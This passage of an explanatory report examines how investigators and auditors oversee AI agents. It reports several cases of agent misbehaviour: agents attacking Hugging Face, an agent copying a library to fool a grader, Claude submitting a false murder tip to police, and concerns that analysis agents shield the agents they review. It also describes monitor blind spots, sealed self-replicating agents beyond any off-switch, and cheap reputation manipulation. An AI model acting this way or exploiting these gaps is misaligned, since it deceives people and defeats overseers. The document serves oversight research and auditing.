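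METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove confidential details. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its judgements in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

### How well people and models find the fault

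If the average transcript had two million tokens, the 1,300 transcripts would come to about two billion words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 65 working years to read them. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In 2025, researchers began to measure how well models can reconstruct what happened from logs. Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, experts marked which agent was to blame and the step at which it made the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than guessing.

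TRAIL, which Deshpande and colleagues at Patronus AI published the same year, uses longer and more realistic records. It has 148 traces of agents answering research questions or repairing software, in which people marked 841 errors. A model has to find each error and classify it. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

*Abduct, Act, Predict*, also from 2025, improved scores on Who&When by having the model propose a hidden cause of the failure, suggest a correction and predict, without rerunning the system, whether the corrected run would have succeeded. Accuracy at finding the step responsible for the failure rose from about 17% to 47% on software-generated systems, and from 12% to 29% on human-designed ones.

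All these results come from models much weaker than the best current ones, so they are a poor guide to what a model can do now. METR's experience in August 2026 is a better guide, though it produced no score. The investigators reported that AI made the work possible in the time they had, but also that their analysis agents made mistakes, most of which a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A search for falsified transcripts missed one by the agent that had started the message board.

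The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described an attempt to insert malicious code at Hugging Face without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR could not rule out that its analysts were shielding the agents they studied, though it saw no specific case of this. An investigator can reduce the risk by having an unrelated model read the same transcripts and by checking a random sample by hand.

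Reading transcripts is still worthwhile because scores may not show how an agent got its result. For the 2025 study *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and used language models to help inspect the logs. The logs showed that some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and that others had misused credit cards while booking flights.

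OpenAI found the same problem when it reviewed the training of the models in the Hugging Face attack. One agent was supposed to recreate a software library without access to the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the automated grader rewarded it for a perfect match. The transcripts showed that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on, while the reward scores recorded it as success.

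### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect, and the model had not seen anyone.

Anthropic described the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to the report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude was instructed not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Based on the transcript, Anthropic thought the model was producing sample content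 and not trying to deceive anyone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model had left the optional name and contact fields blank, which fits that reading. Anthropic added that its view might change with further analysis.

This is a fairly good explanation. The record contains the instructions, the page, the words of the tip and the gap in the rules that allowed it. The police could also check the record from their side. After Anthropic told them about the tip, they found it in the website's records, marked as spam (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

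Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, which was much too late for oversight. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic ended the automated test that produced the tip only after the discovery. If nobody reads a complete record while the agent is still working, people can use it to explain an incident afterwards but not to step in.

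Anthropic's earlier search for security incidents shows that much of such a delay can pass before anyone looks at the logs. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 stored test runs, and it found three in which Claude had reached the open internet, as Fortune (2026) reports. The earliest incidents dated from April, so their transcripts had been available for about three months when the review began on 23 July. Anthropic published the results a week later.

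In July, only the website's spam filter kept the false tip from reaching investigators. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that Anthropic has since built to run during its tests. When a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have stopped the false tip, because that model was supposed to be on the web and had no rule against submitting forms. A monitor would have had to recognise that a made-up statement to the police about a murder was harmful even though no instruction forbade it.

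## Agents on decentralised infrastructure

OpenAI and Anthropic could work out what their agents had done because the agents ran on machines the companies controlled and left transcripts there. Some people deliberately run agents where no company keeps such a record and no single party can switch the agent off. These agents are the hardest to oversee through monitoring or logs.

### Smart contracts, sealed hardware and rented machines

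A blockchain is a ledger that anyone can read, with identical copies kept on thousands of computers. The computers add an entry only if it follows the network's rules. To spend money on the blockchain, a person or program signs a transaction with a private key, which is a long secret number. The ledger shows the address that the key controls, but not who holds the key.

A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger. Every computer in the network runs it and checks the result. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) explains that once a contract is published, not even its author can change or stop it unless its code allows it.

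Blockchains are far too slow to run a language model, because every computer on the network would have to repeat all of the model's arithmetic. The model therefore runs elsewhere, often in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer where the hardware stops others, including the machine's administrator, from reading or altering what a program does. Intel, AMD and Arm all have TEE designs, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips extend the protection to the processors that run AI models.

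Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is inside:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
3. The outsider checks the signature, hashes the published code and compares the two hashes.

If they match, the machine loaded that code. The proof doesn't show whether the code is harmless or what the agent has read and decided since it started.

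A decentralised physical infrastructure network (DePIN) rents out hardware that belongs to many independent operators. Smart contracts match customers with machines and pay the operators in tokens, so customers don't have to give their names to a sales department. Phala Network is a DePIN whose operators rent out machines with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which prevent the operators from seeing what their customers run.

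### One agent, and what an investigator could find

Suppose the thief behind the forged invoice hands the work to an agent of this kind. The thief rents a machine with tokens, loads an open-weight model and a harness into the TEE, and leaves the agent to run on its own. The agent generates its private key inside the TEE, so even the thief doesn't know the key. It then sends invoices to hundreds of firms, asks them to pay in a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency tied to an ordinary currency), and uses some of the money to rent the machine for another month.

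| Evidence | Where it is | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to and from the agent's address | The public ledger | Everyone |
| The code the agent started with | The attestation, if somebody has published matching code | Anyone who compares the hashes |
| The forged invoices | The victims' mailboxes | The victims and their mail hosts |
| How hard the machine works and how much data it sends | The rented machine | Its operator |
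| Instructions, memory, reasoning and list of targets | The TEE | Nobody outside it |
| The private key | The TEE | Nobody outside it |
| The thief's name | Possibly the records of a currency exchange | The exchange, if the thief used one |

The investigator mainly loses the transcript. If the thief had run the agent on an ordinary laptop, police who seized it might have found the instructions and the list of targets. The rented machine would give them encrypted memory that its operator could not decrypt, even under a court order.

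The thief may be easier to identify. The thief had to get the first tokens somewhere, and exchanges that sell them for euros usually check customers' identities, so one careless purchase could link a person to the agent.

### Why people build them

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying agents on decentralised infrastructure and analysed ten recorded talks. The main motive they found was distrust of whoever would otherwise be in charge.

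Keeping an agent's only key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) assures depositors that the developer cannot take their money, and attestation lets them check the code that controls the funds. One interviewee said that investors worry less about an insider suddenly selling a token when an agent holds the keys. Other interviewees wanted agents that no company could censor or edit. The creator of a blockchain social app valued continuity, because an agent can keep carrying out a policy as people come and go.

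The worry about theft is serious, since people who look after other people's money do sometimes steal it. It also explains why an overseer can't simply ask developers to build in access for inspectors to read or change the agent, because a dishonest developer could use the same access.

But a TEE does not protect against the agent's own mistakes, or against people who manipulate it through ordinary messages. One interviewee described how strangers mentioned "Betty's token" in an agent's social media feed until the agent treated the token as its own. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police casts doubt on another interviewee's view that AI systems won't trick people as humans do. The researchers recruited interviewees through direct outreach and referrals, so the study is better evidence of what builders hope for than of what users get.

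Agents also use blockchains for a more practical reason. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that a software agent cannot simply become a customer of a regulated bank, which has to open an account, check identities and settle who is liable. On a blockchain, a program with a key can start trading at once.

### Spore.fun, Truth Terminal and Freysa

Spore.fun comes closest to the agent in the table. Marvin Tong of Phala Network developed it as a system in which agents compete and reproduce, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Each agent issues its own token. When the token's price times its total supply reaches $500,000, the agent can start two "child" agents, and the token's holders vote on what the children should be like. The children also vary at random in how often they post, how their prompts are worded and how they trade.

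By May 2026 there had been five generations of agents. Hu and Rong write that even the people who deployed the agents cannot inspect them, seize their funds or end their execution. But in an interview, a developer told Hu and colleagues that the team had added a kill switch that stops the server from running an agent if its market value falls for two weeks. The developer also described a system that can give control over updates to one key, several key holders or a token vote.

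The two accounts may describe different versions, or Hu and Rong may mean that nobody can stop an agent at will. Either way, an investigator should check who can change the code rather than rely on the label "sovereign". This switch is also a poor safety measure because it stops unpopular agents, and an agent whose fraud pushed up the price of its token would keep running.

Truth Terminal, known as the first AI crypto millionaire, had much less independence than its reputation suggests. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on an open Llama model and let it post on X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and fans launched a token, GOAT, that peaked at a valuation of $1 billion. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that Ayrey filtered the bot's responses before posting them, although IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* describes it as generating its content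 without human involvement. In CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview that calls Ayrey the bot's "human operator", he describes choosing among branches of the model's text. An overseer could have questioned a named person who had seen the rejected drafts as well as the posts. Ayrey could have stopped posting, and X could have suspended the account.

In Freysa, a game run in late 2024, players paid to send messages to an agent that guarded a prize fund, and tried to persuade it to hand over the money. Hu and Rong count the agent's decisions as sovereign within that narrow area, because people could override them only by persuasion. The players' messages were public, so when someone won, everyone could read the argument that had worked. This made Freysa the easiest of the three to study, although its decisions about the money were binding. The rules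 of the game limited the agent to one fund and one decision.

### The argument against monitoring and logs

Hu and Rong call ordinary governance "normative address", meaning that someone communicates a rule to a person or organisation that can understand and follow it. Licences, audits and prison sentences all work this way. Their case against applying it to decentralised agents runs roughly as follows:

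1. Governing by address requires an identifiable party, a way to detect whether that party complies, an authority with jurisdiction, and a party whose response changes what the system does.
2. Anyone can run an agent in a TEE on a network that requires no permission, and then not even the machine's administrator can observe it.
3. So nobody can detect whether such an agent complies.
4. Monitoring and activity logs presuppose that somebody can observe the agent, so they have no basis here.

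The other requirements can fail too. A pseudonymous deployer may be impossible to identify. Agents can move to countries with looser rules, as Bitcoin miners did after China banned mining in 2021. A deployer who has given up all control can't change the agent even if a court orders it.

The third step does not follow from the second. Even when nobody can watch a computation, others can sometimes tell whether the agent has broken a rule. This depends on the rule, as it did for the purchasing agent. Anyone with a copy of the ledger can check whether the agent has paid a banned address. But if the rule is that the agent must consult its list of past payees before each payment, nobody outside the TEE can check whether it did so, unless the code enforces the rule.

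### Tornado Cash and the two gaps

Hu and Rong distinguish an accountability gap, where there is nobody to hold responsible, from an incapacitation gap, where there may be somebody to hold responsible but nothing that person does will stop the system. If police caught the thief with the sealed agent, the accountability gap would close, but the thief might still be unable to stop the invoices.

Their main example of an incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where money came from. Users pay equal amounts into a pool. To withdraw the money to a new address later, they provide a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits. The proof doesn't reveal which one. If 500 people have deposited the same sum, a withdrawal could belong to any of them.

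In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Tornado Cash co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, but the service's smart contracts kept working. Everyone could see each deposit and withdrawal, and the authorities knew who had written the code. Better monitoring would not have helped them stop the contracts, because nobody could turn them off.

Tornado Cash's code survived US sanctions, but the money flowing through it fell sharply because companies that connect users to the blockchain complied with the sanctions. In November 2024 a US appeals court held that contracts nobody could alter were not property that the Treasury could sanction, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The incapacitation gap therefore had a legal effect, even though the sanctions had worked.

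Even the code can be overridden if enough of the network's users agree. In 2016, after an attacker drained The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts, Ethereum's users changed the ledger's rules to undo the theft. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) cites the episode to show how hard it is to stop a contract. Undoing the theft took a contested split of the whole network, which no overseer could count on for a €6,200 fraud.

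### What sealing leaves in view

For some questions, a public ledger is better than any company's log, because anyone can read it without permission and nobody can quietly edit it after a complaint. If the firm had paid the forged invoice in a stablecoin, it could have watched the money move from address to address within minutes. With an ordinary transfer, it depends on the thief's bank to find out where the money went.

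However, the ledger records very little of what an agent does. It would show a payment of €6,200, but not the invoice, the email or the reason for the payment. An agent can also make its payments harder to trace by spreading its money over many addresses or using a mixer such as Tornado Cash. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the tasks registered agents carry out could not be observed, because the work happens off the ledger.

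A TEE hides the computation from its host, but not the agent's effects on other people. The forged invoices would still be in the victims' mailboxes, and the firm's own purchasing agent would still have a trace of what it received and paid. An investigator could establish what happened to each known victim. Finding other victims, or learning what instructions the agent was following, would be much harder. METR could form a view of why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only because it could read their reasoning, and no one could read this agent's reasoning.

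The seal can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from Intel and AMD machines, including some of the keys that sign attestations. It requires physical access to the server. A cloud company can restrict that access, but a DePIN operator owns the machine and can open it at home. The attack therefore creates a risk for depositors who trusted the seal, and an overseer would be unwise to rely on the attack to gain access.

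Attestation could make logging more trustworthy than it is at an ordinary company. A developer could publish a harness with a built-in logger that encrypts each entry so that only an auditor can read it. The logger would send each entry to the auditor and block the agent's action until it received a receipt. Otherwise, the machine's operator could cut the connection and let the agent continue unrecorded. Anyone could use attestation to confirm that the agent started with this code, and if the code allowed no updates, not even the developer could switch the logger off later.

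But a permissionless network doesn't require anyone to include a logger. The operator earns the same tokens with or without one, and the thief would leave it out. Pressure to include one would have to come from those the agent deals with, such as an exchange that refused to trade with agents that could not prove they were running a logger.

Those outside parties have more power than the word "sovereign" implies. An agent needs machines, money and usually other companies' software. A developer at a gaming studio told Hu and colleagues that most of today's agents collapse if they lose their data feeds or API access. The operator of a rented machine can shut it down even without being able to see the agent running on it. Companies that issue stablecoins can freeze the money at an address without access to the agent's memory. They need only evidence of the fraud, which the victims have.

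None of this guarantees that an agent is gone. Another interviewee said it is technically very difficult to prove that a stopped agent will not restart elsewhere. Hu and Rong are right that sealed execution deprives investigators of the transcript, and so of most of the methods they used on OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. But they overstate the case if they mean "detectability" to cover everything an agent does to the outside world.

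### The ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for giving agents a public identity on a blockchain. It has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it, the reputation registry collects reviews, and the validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work. Hu and Rong present the standard as a partial answer to the accountability gap, since an unregistered agent cannot build a reputation in the system. They also suggest that the validation registry could partly restore detectability by letting others verify an agent's outputs without seeing the computation.

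Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
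| Rated agents with no valid reviews once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the registrations, or 7%, look like working agents, and that count is generous because a declared service may not work. The total number of registrations therefore overstates the number of agents by a factor of more than ten. On Ethereum, 53% of registrations never linked to a file, and the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents.

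The reviews are worse. The registry accepts almost any number as a score, so one reviewer can set an agent's simple average wherever they like. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, a single new review of

v = (n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to t. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9. One review of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

The standard's designers warn against taking a simple average of all reviews, and expect others to build services that identify reliable reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found no such services in operation. They also found no deployment on the three main networks of the validation registry, which Hu and Rong hoped would restore detectability. The figures cover only the first few months, and Xiong's team sent its findings to the standard's proposers, so later versions may do better.

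A more basic problem, which better reviews would not fix, is that registration identifies an agent to other users of the registry without revealing anything about the person behind it. The thief could register the invoice agent, buy it a good reputation for a few cents and remain anonymous.

### Whether agents can pay their own way

An agent that depends on its deployer's money stops when the money does. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor pays for everything. At the next, the agent earns enough to cover its own costs. An agent at the third level can also copy itself to new machines, and one at the fourth can change its own methods as conditions change. The step to the second level requires the agent to break even:

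expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

In April 2026 they judged that agents were not yet reliably capable of this. They relied partly on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent they cited managed 2.5%, a figure from October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high-effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

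The success rate greatly affects whether an agent breaks even. Suppose a customer pays $200 for a project, but only if the work is of professional quality. At a success rate of 2.5%, an agent earns an average of $5 per attempt, so it must spend less than that on each attempt to make a profit. At 41.3%, it earns about $83.

Even so, an agent that scores well on the benchmark may not be able to earn an income. The index supplies the projects, whereas an agent in business has to find customers, pass a freelance site's identity checks and keep getting work despite bad reviews from customers whose projects failed. If thousands of agents compete for the same work, the price will fall towards the cost of running them. A company that serves a closed model can also see what an agent sends it and can cut the agent off. To avoid this, an agent would need an open-weight model, and those are some months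 behind closed models.

There is little evidence of how much agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, but their source is a LinkedIn post. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week. On those numbers, an agent might just about break even. Spore.fun's agents get most of their money from selling their own tokens, so they last as long as people want to speculate on those tokens. I would not call them independent of humans, and Qu and colleagues call such agents economically limited.

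Once an agent can pay for copies of itself, its survival depends on whether it makes them faster than overseers remove them. Suppose ten copies are running, each starts a new one every 20 days on average, and overseers take 10 days on average to find and stop each copy. After a month, about two are left. If finding and stopping a copy takes 40 days, there are about 21. Monitoring still matters, but the companies that sell computing and other services would have to do it, because there is no deployer.

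Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but cannot rule them out, and that even a few could do a lot of harm. Both points are reasonable, but the first shows only that such agents are possible, and a sensible response depends on how many there are. Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, goes further and calls them inevitable. Ball reports meeting people, some well funded, who intend to release swarms of such agents. In Ball's view, the cost of computing is the only natural limit on their spread. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not self-sovereign, because they never copied their model off OpenAI's machines.

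### Rules built into protocols

Hu and Rong want to build rules into the infrastructure a sealed agent uses, since nobody may be able to instruct the agent or its owner. These protocol rules would make a forbidden action fail, whereas ordinary rules rely on punishing whoever takes it. Their example is ERC-8183, a draft standard for paying agents. The customer's money goes into a smart contract, which releases it only after an evaluator confirms that the work is done. A further check can block the job if the agent's reputation is too low.

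Such a contract would work well against some frauds, because a firm that paid invoices through it would not lose its money until an evaluator had confirmed the delivery. But this protection depends on the evaluator, who might be a second agent belonging to the same thief. Checking the evaluator's reputation gives little protection when a reputation costs less than a cent. The rules also bind only agents that use the protocol, and Hu and Rong concede that an agent can move to a more permissive one.

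They set four ethical conditions for such rules. Legitimacy requires that the people who write a rule have some authority to do so, which a vote weighted by token holdings may not give them. Contestability requires that others can challenge and change the rule, for example through an upgrade process or an expiry date. Transparency requires a readable account of what the code does and which trade-offs it makes, because publishing the code is not enough. Non-domination requires that designers, rich token holders or powerful operators cannot use the protocol to exercise arbitrary power over everyone else.

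These are good conditions, but contestability undermines part of the case for protocols. If a recognised group can change the rules, a court can identify that group and order it to act. Hu and Rong partly accept this. They expect pressure to move "upstream" to identifiable organisations, such as chip manufacturers, the maintainers of blockchain software and certification bodies. Protocol governance then looks more like ordinary regulation applied to different companies than a replacement for it.

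### Persistent identities

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes extending traceable identities to agents that nobody owns. Each of these self-sovereign agents would have a lasting identity, and if it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets. Ball opposes a complete ban, arguing that agents shut out of lawful work would turn to crime. Agents without an owner would still be barred from some activities, such as buying houses or operating bulldozers.

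One advantage of the scheme over monitoring is that a shop or an exchange can refuse an agent without knowing anything about its reasoning. Its weakness is that software can be copied. If the authorities blacklist the invoice agent, its next copy can register under a new key, and ERC-8004's prices are too low to slow it down. Ball raises the possibility of blacklisting every self-sovereign agent built on the same model, which would deal with copies but also punish agents that had done nothing wrong.

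Another way to make a new identity harder to get is to require a human owner. Hu and Fangting wrote a design fiction about this, a mock standard dated 2035 that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. They then imagine ways to break it, in which attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and an agent hires people to pass identity checks and pose as its owner. The weakness is plausible, since people already lend their names to shell companies for money.

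It may be harder for an agent to fake money than to fake a person. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could require self-sovereign agents to carry insurance or post a bond. If an agent had to lock up €10,000 before it could send invoices through a payment service, and lost it if a fraud was discovered, the agent would lose money by stealing €6,200 once. To profit, it would have to cheat at least two firms before anybody noticed. The size of the bond would therefore have to depend on how quickly victims complain, and the firm took three weeks.

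## Testing whether an oversight scheme can see what it claims to see

Suppose the software company that runs the purchasing agent tells the firm's bank that it logs everything its agents do, and the bank asks an auditor to check. The auditor can't find what the log omits by reading the log alone, so they need to check it against events they know about independently. They can either plant those events or take them from a record that somebody else kept.

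### An auditor's procedure

The auditor first lists the questions that the scheme has to answer and names the record that would answer each one:

| Question | Record that answers it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent pay an account the firm had never used? | Payment requests, list of past payees | Software company, firm |
| What did the agent read before it paid? | The email as the agent received it | Software company |
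| Who set the task and approved the payment? | Task history, approvals with the screen the approver saw | Software company |
| Who changed the agent's rules, and when? | History of settings | Software company |
| Which agent sent the request? | Agent identifier on the bank's entry | Bank |

The scheme fails on any question that has no record listed beside it. For the other questions, the auditor has to check whether the listed records exist in practice. Coverage, attribution, timeliness and access are the easiest of the eight conditions for oversight to test by experiment.

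A coverage test starts with a list of the company's agents. Staff usually compile it by declaring what they run, and they leave things out. Bandara and colleagues propose finding undeclared AI systems by searching the data that observability tools already collect. This would find a forgotten project that still reports to one of those tools, but not an agent on an employee's laptop that reports to none. The auditor then uses the planted events and outside records described below to check whether the listed agents' actions reach the log.

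To test attribution, the auditor picks 50 payments from the bank's statement and asks the company to name, for each one, the agent, the task, the settings in force and the person who assigned the task. The sample has to come from the bank because the company's own log contains only the payments that the company recorded.

Pistillo and colleagues divide delay into the time from the action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI had published only the time to detection, it would have disclosed roughly a tenth of the delay. The auditor should also plant many events at once, because reviewers who keep up on an ordinary day may fall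 behind in a crisis. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear.

To test access, the auditor asks the software company, the bank and the mail host for all their records of one payment, as an investigator would, and times how long it takes to get everything in readable form. If the mail host deletes its records after 30 days but requires a court order that takes six weeks, the records will be gone before an investigator can get them.

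### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the auditor introduces harmless events and then looks for them in the record. US regulators already require such tests in other fields. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, the Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images airport screeners are watching, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the laboratories.

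For the purchasing agent, the auditor could invent a supplier, open a bank account for it and send the agent 300 small invoices over several weeks. The auditor would keep the list of invoices secret from whoever runs the log, and return the money afterwards. A senior person at the firm and another at the bank would have to know about the test, so that nobody reports it to the police as fraud.

Suppose the log contains all 300 payments. By the same arithmetic as for replays, a log that missed each such payment independently with a probability of 1% or more would have had less than a 5% chance of recording them all. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When a test finds every event, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3 divided by the number of events. If the log had missed three of the 300 payments, the limit would rise to about 2.6%.

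Small tests provide much less evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes software that looks for unapproved agents on company computers. The software detected all 12 planted agents in most runs, but caught two of them in only three out of five runs. Even detecting 12 out of 12 would be compatible with a miss rate of 22%.

The 1% limit also holds only if the planted events are a fair sample of the real ones, which no calculation on the test results can check. All 300 invoices arrived by email, and the agent paid them through the harness's payment tool. If the agent makes a tenth of its real payments by running a script that the harness doesn't log, the true miss rate is at least 10%, and testing another 3,000 emailed invoices would not reveal it.

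The score of 12 out of 12 in *Detecting Shadow AI* is a narrow result. Four of the AI providers in the test share internet addresses with other websites, so a connection to one of them was too weak a sign to count as a detection. The software caught the agents that used these providers only because they also ran a command-line program. Without that program, the software would probably have missed them.

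The auditor should therefore list every route by which the agent can act, and plant events on each. With five routes, a 1% limit for each takes 1,500 events. The list will still leave out routes nobody thought of, and an agent trying to avoid detection will look for those.

Seeded tests can also cover the people who read the alerts. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, has planted failures in real transcripts to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors. But Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers. GovAI wants companies to publish how often those reviewers escalate the planted attacks they receive and how long detection takes. It adds that the figures are of little use unless the planted attacks resemble real ones. Even good tests probably overstate how well the scheme works, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test.

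### Reconciling independent logs

An auditor can also compare two records of the same events. Suppose over three months the software company logs 900 payments by the agent. The bank, which tags payments it recognises as an agent's, logs 800. The auditor matches the two records by amount, account and reference, and finds 720 payments in both.

The company's log therefore contains 720 of the bank's 800 payments, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all the agent's payments, then 900 is 90% of the total:

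total ≈ 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

One log contains 900 payments and the other 800, with 720 in both, so together they contain 980 different payments. The overlap implies a total of about 1,000 (900 × 800 / 720), so about 20 payments are in neither log, though chance alone makes that figure uncertain by about 10 either way. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

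Bad matching can distort the result. If 40 payments were really in both logs but mistyped references hid the matches, the correct overlap is 760, the estimated total falls to about 947, and only about 7 payments are in neither log. The auditor should examine the unmatched entries before doing the calculation. Some of the company's entries may also be requests that the bank refused, which never became payments.

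The method assumes that the logs are independent, so a payment's presence in one doesn't change its chance of being in the other. If the bank tags payments using a list from the software company, the logs will agree almost perfectly even if both miss many payments.

An unmonitored route breaks the assumption in a more dangerous way. Suppose the agent also made 200 payments from a cryptocurrency wallet, and neither the harness nor the bank recorded them. The two logs still hold 900 and 800 payments with 720 in common, so the estimate is still 1,000. But the true total is 1,200, and 220 payments are in neither log.

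Ways for AI agents to make payments without a bank are becoming more common. The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 46 MCP servers that could make payments in January 2025 and more than 1,200 a year later, many of them for cryptocurrency. The count doesn't show how many agents use these servers, but an auditor can no longer assume that all of an agent's payments go through a bank.

Checking the account balance avoids the independence assumption. If the firm's account started at €500,000, received €40,000 and now holds €180,000, then €360,000 has left it. If the logged payments add up to €353,800, the remaining €6,200 is unaccounted for. This check works only for accounts the auditor knows about. To find the wallet, the auditor could look for transfers from the firm to a currency exchange, or for deliveries that no recorded payment covers.

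### What developers disclose and who can check it

Few outsiders are in a position to run these tests, so most have to rely on what developers publish. The latest edition of the AI Agent Index describes its 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. Besides the ten that gave users detailed records of their actions, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found:

- 12 that offered users no monitoring of their usage, or only a notice when they reached a limit
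- 20 with a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and 4 that ran autonomously without one
- 25 with no published results from internal safety tests
- 23 with no public information about testing by outsiders

These counts measure what developers disclose. The monitoring entries describe what a user can see, so a developer that shows users nothing may still keep a full log. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers ran no experiments on the agents, and the companies behind only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments. So the Index is good evidence of how little a customer can learn before buying an agent, but weak evidence of how well developers monitor.

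AI companies publish more about the agents they use internally, but their coverage claims have limits that are easy to overlook. Anthropic's figures cover its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI monitors its frontier models in "most" settings. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes companies where a single monitor covers almost all internal coding work, with the uncovered remainder mostly in custom-built or local setups. A gap there is especially bad because tests based on ordinary work are least informative about unusual setups.

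According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests where the attack on Hugging Face began. A percentage of traffic gives a routine coding session the same weight as a hacking test with the safeguards off, so companies should report coverage separately for their riskiest work.

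Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors with this kind of access. The monitoring missed all calls made by sub-agents. Changing a single setting could also make an agent's traffic appear to come from somewhere else, and the monitors would then probably skip it. METR thought outsiders were very unlikely to find this second flaw without knowing Anthropic's systems. A published coverage figure would not have revealed either problem, which is a strong argument for inside access.

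The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators, but the public may still have little to read. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its AI safety law, and California requires summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, by default every three months. These arrangements cover only a handful of companies and their most powerful models. A firm buying a purchasing agent has only its contract to rely on, so before signing it should ask for the right to run seeded tests.

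### Three ways to run the purchasing agent

The tests give different results depending on where the agent runs. In the table, the overseer is the bank, which has to decide whether the agent may make payments.

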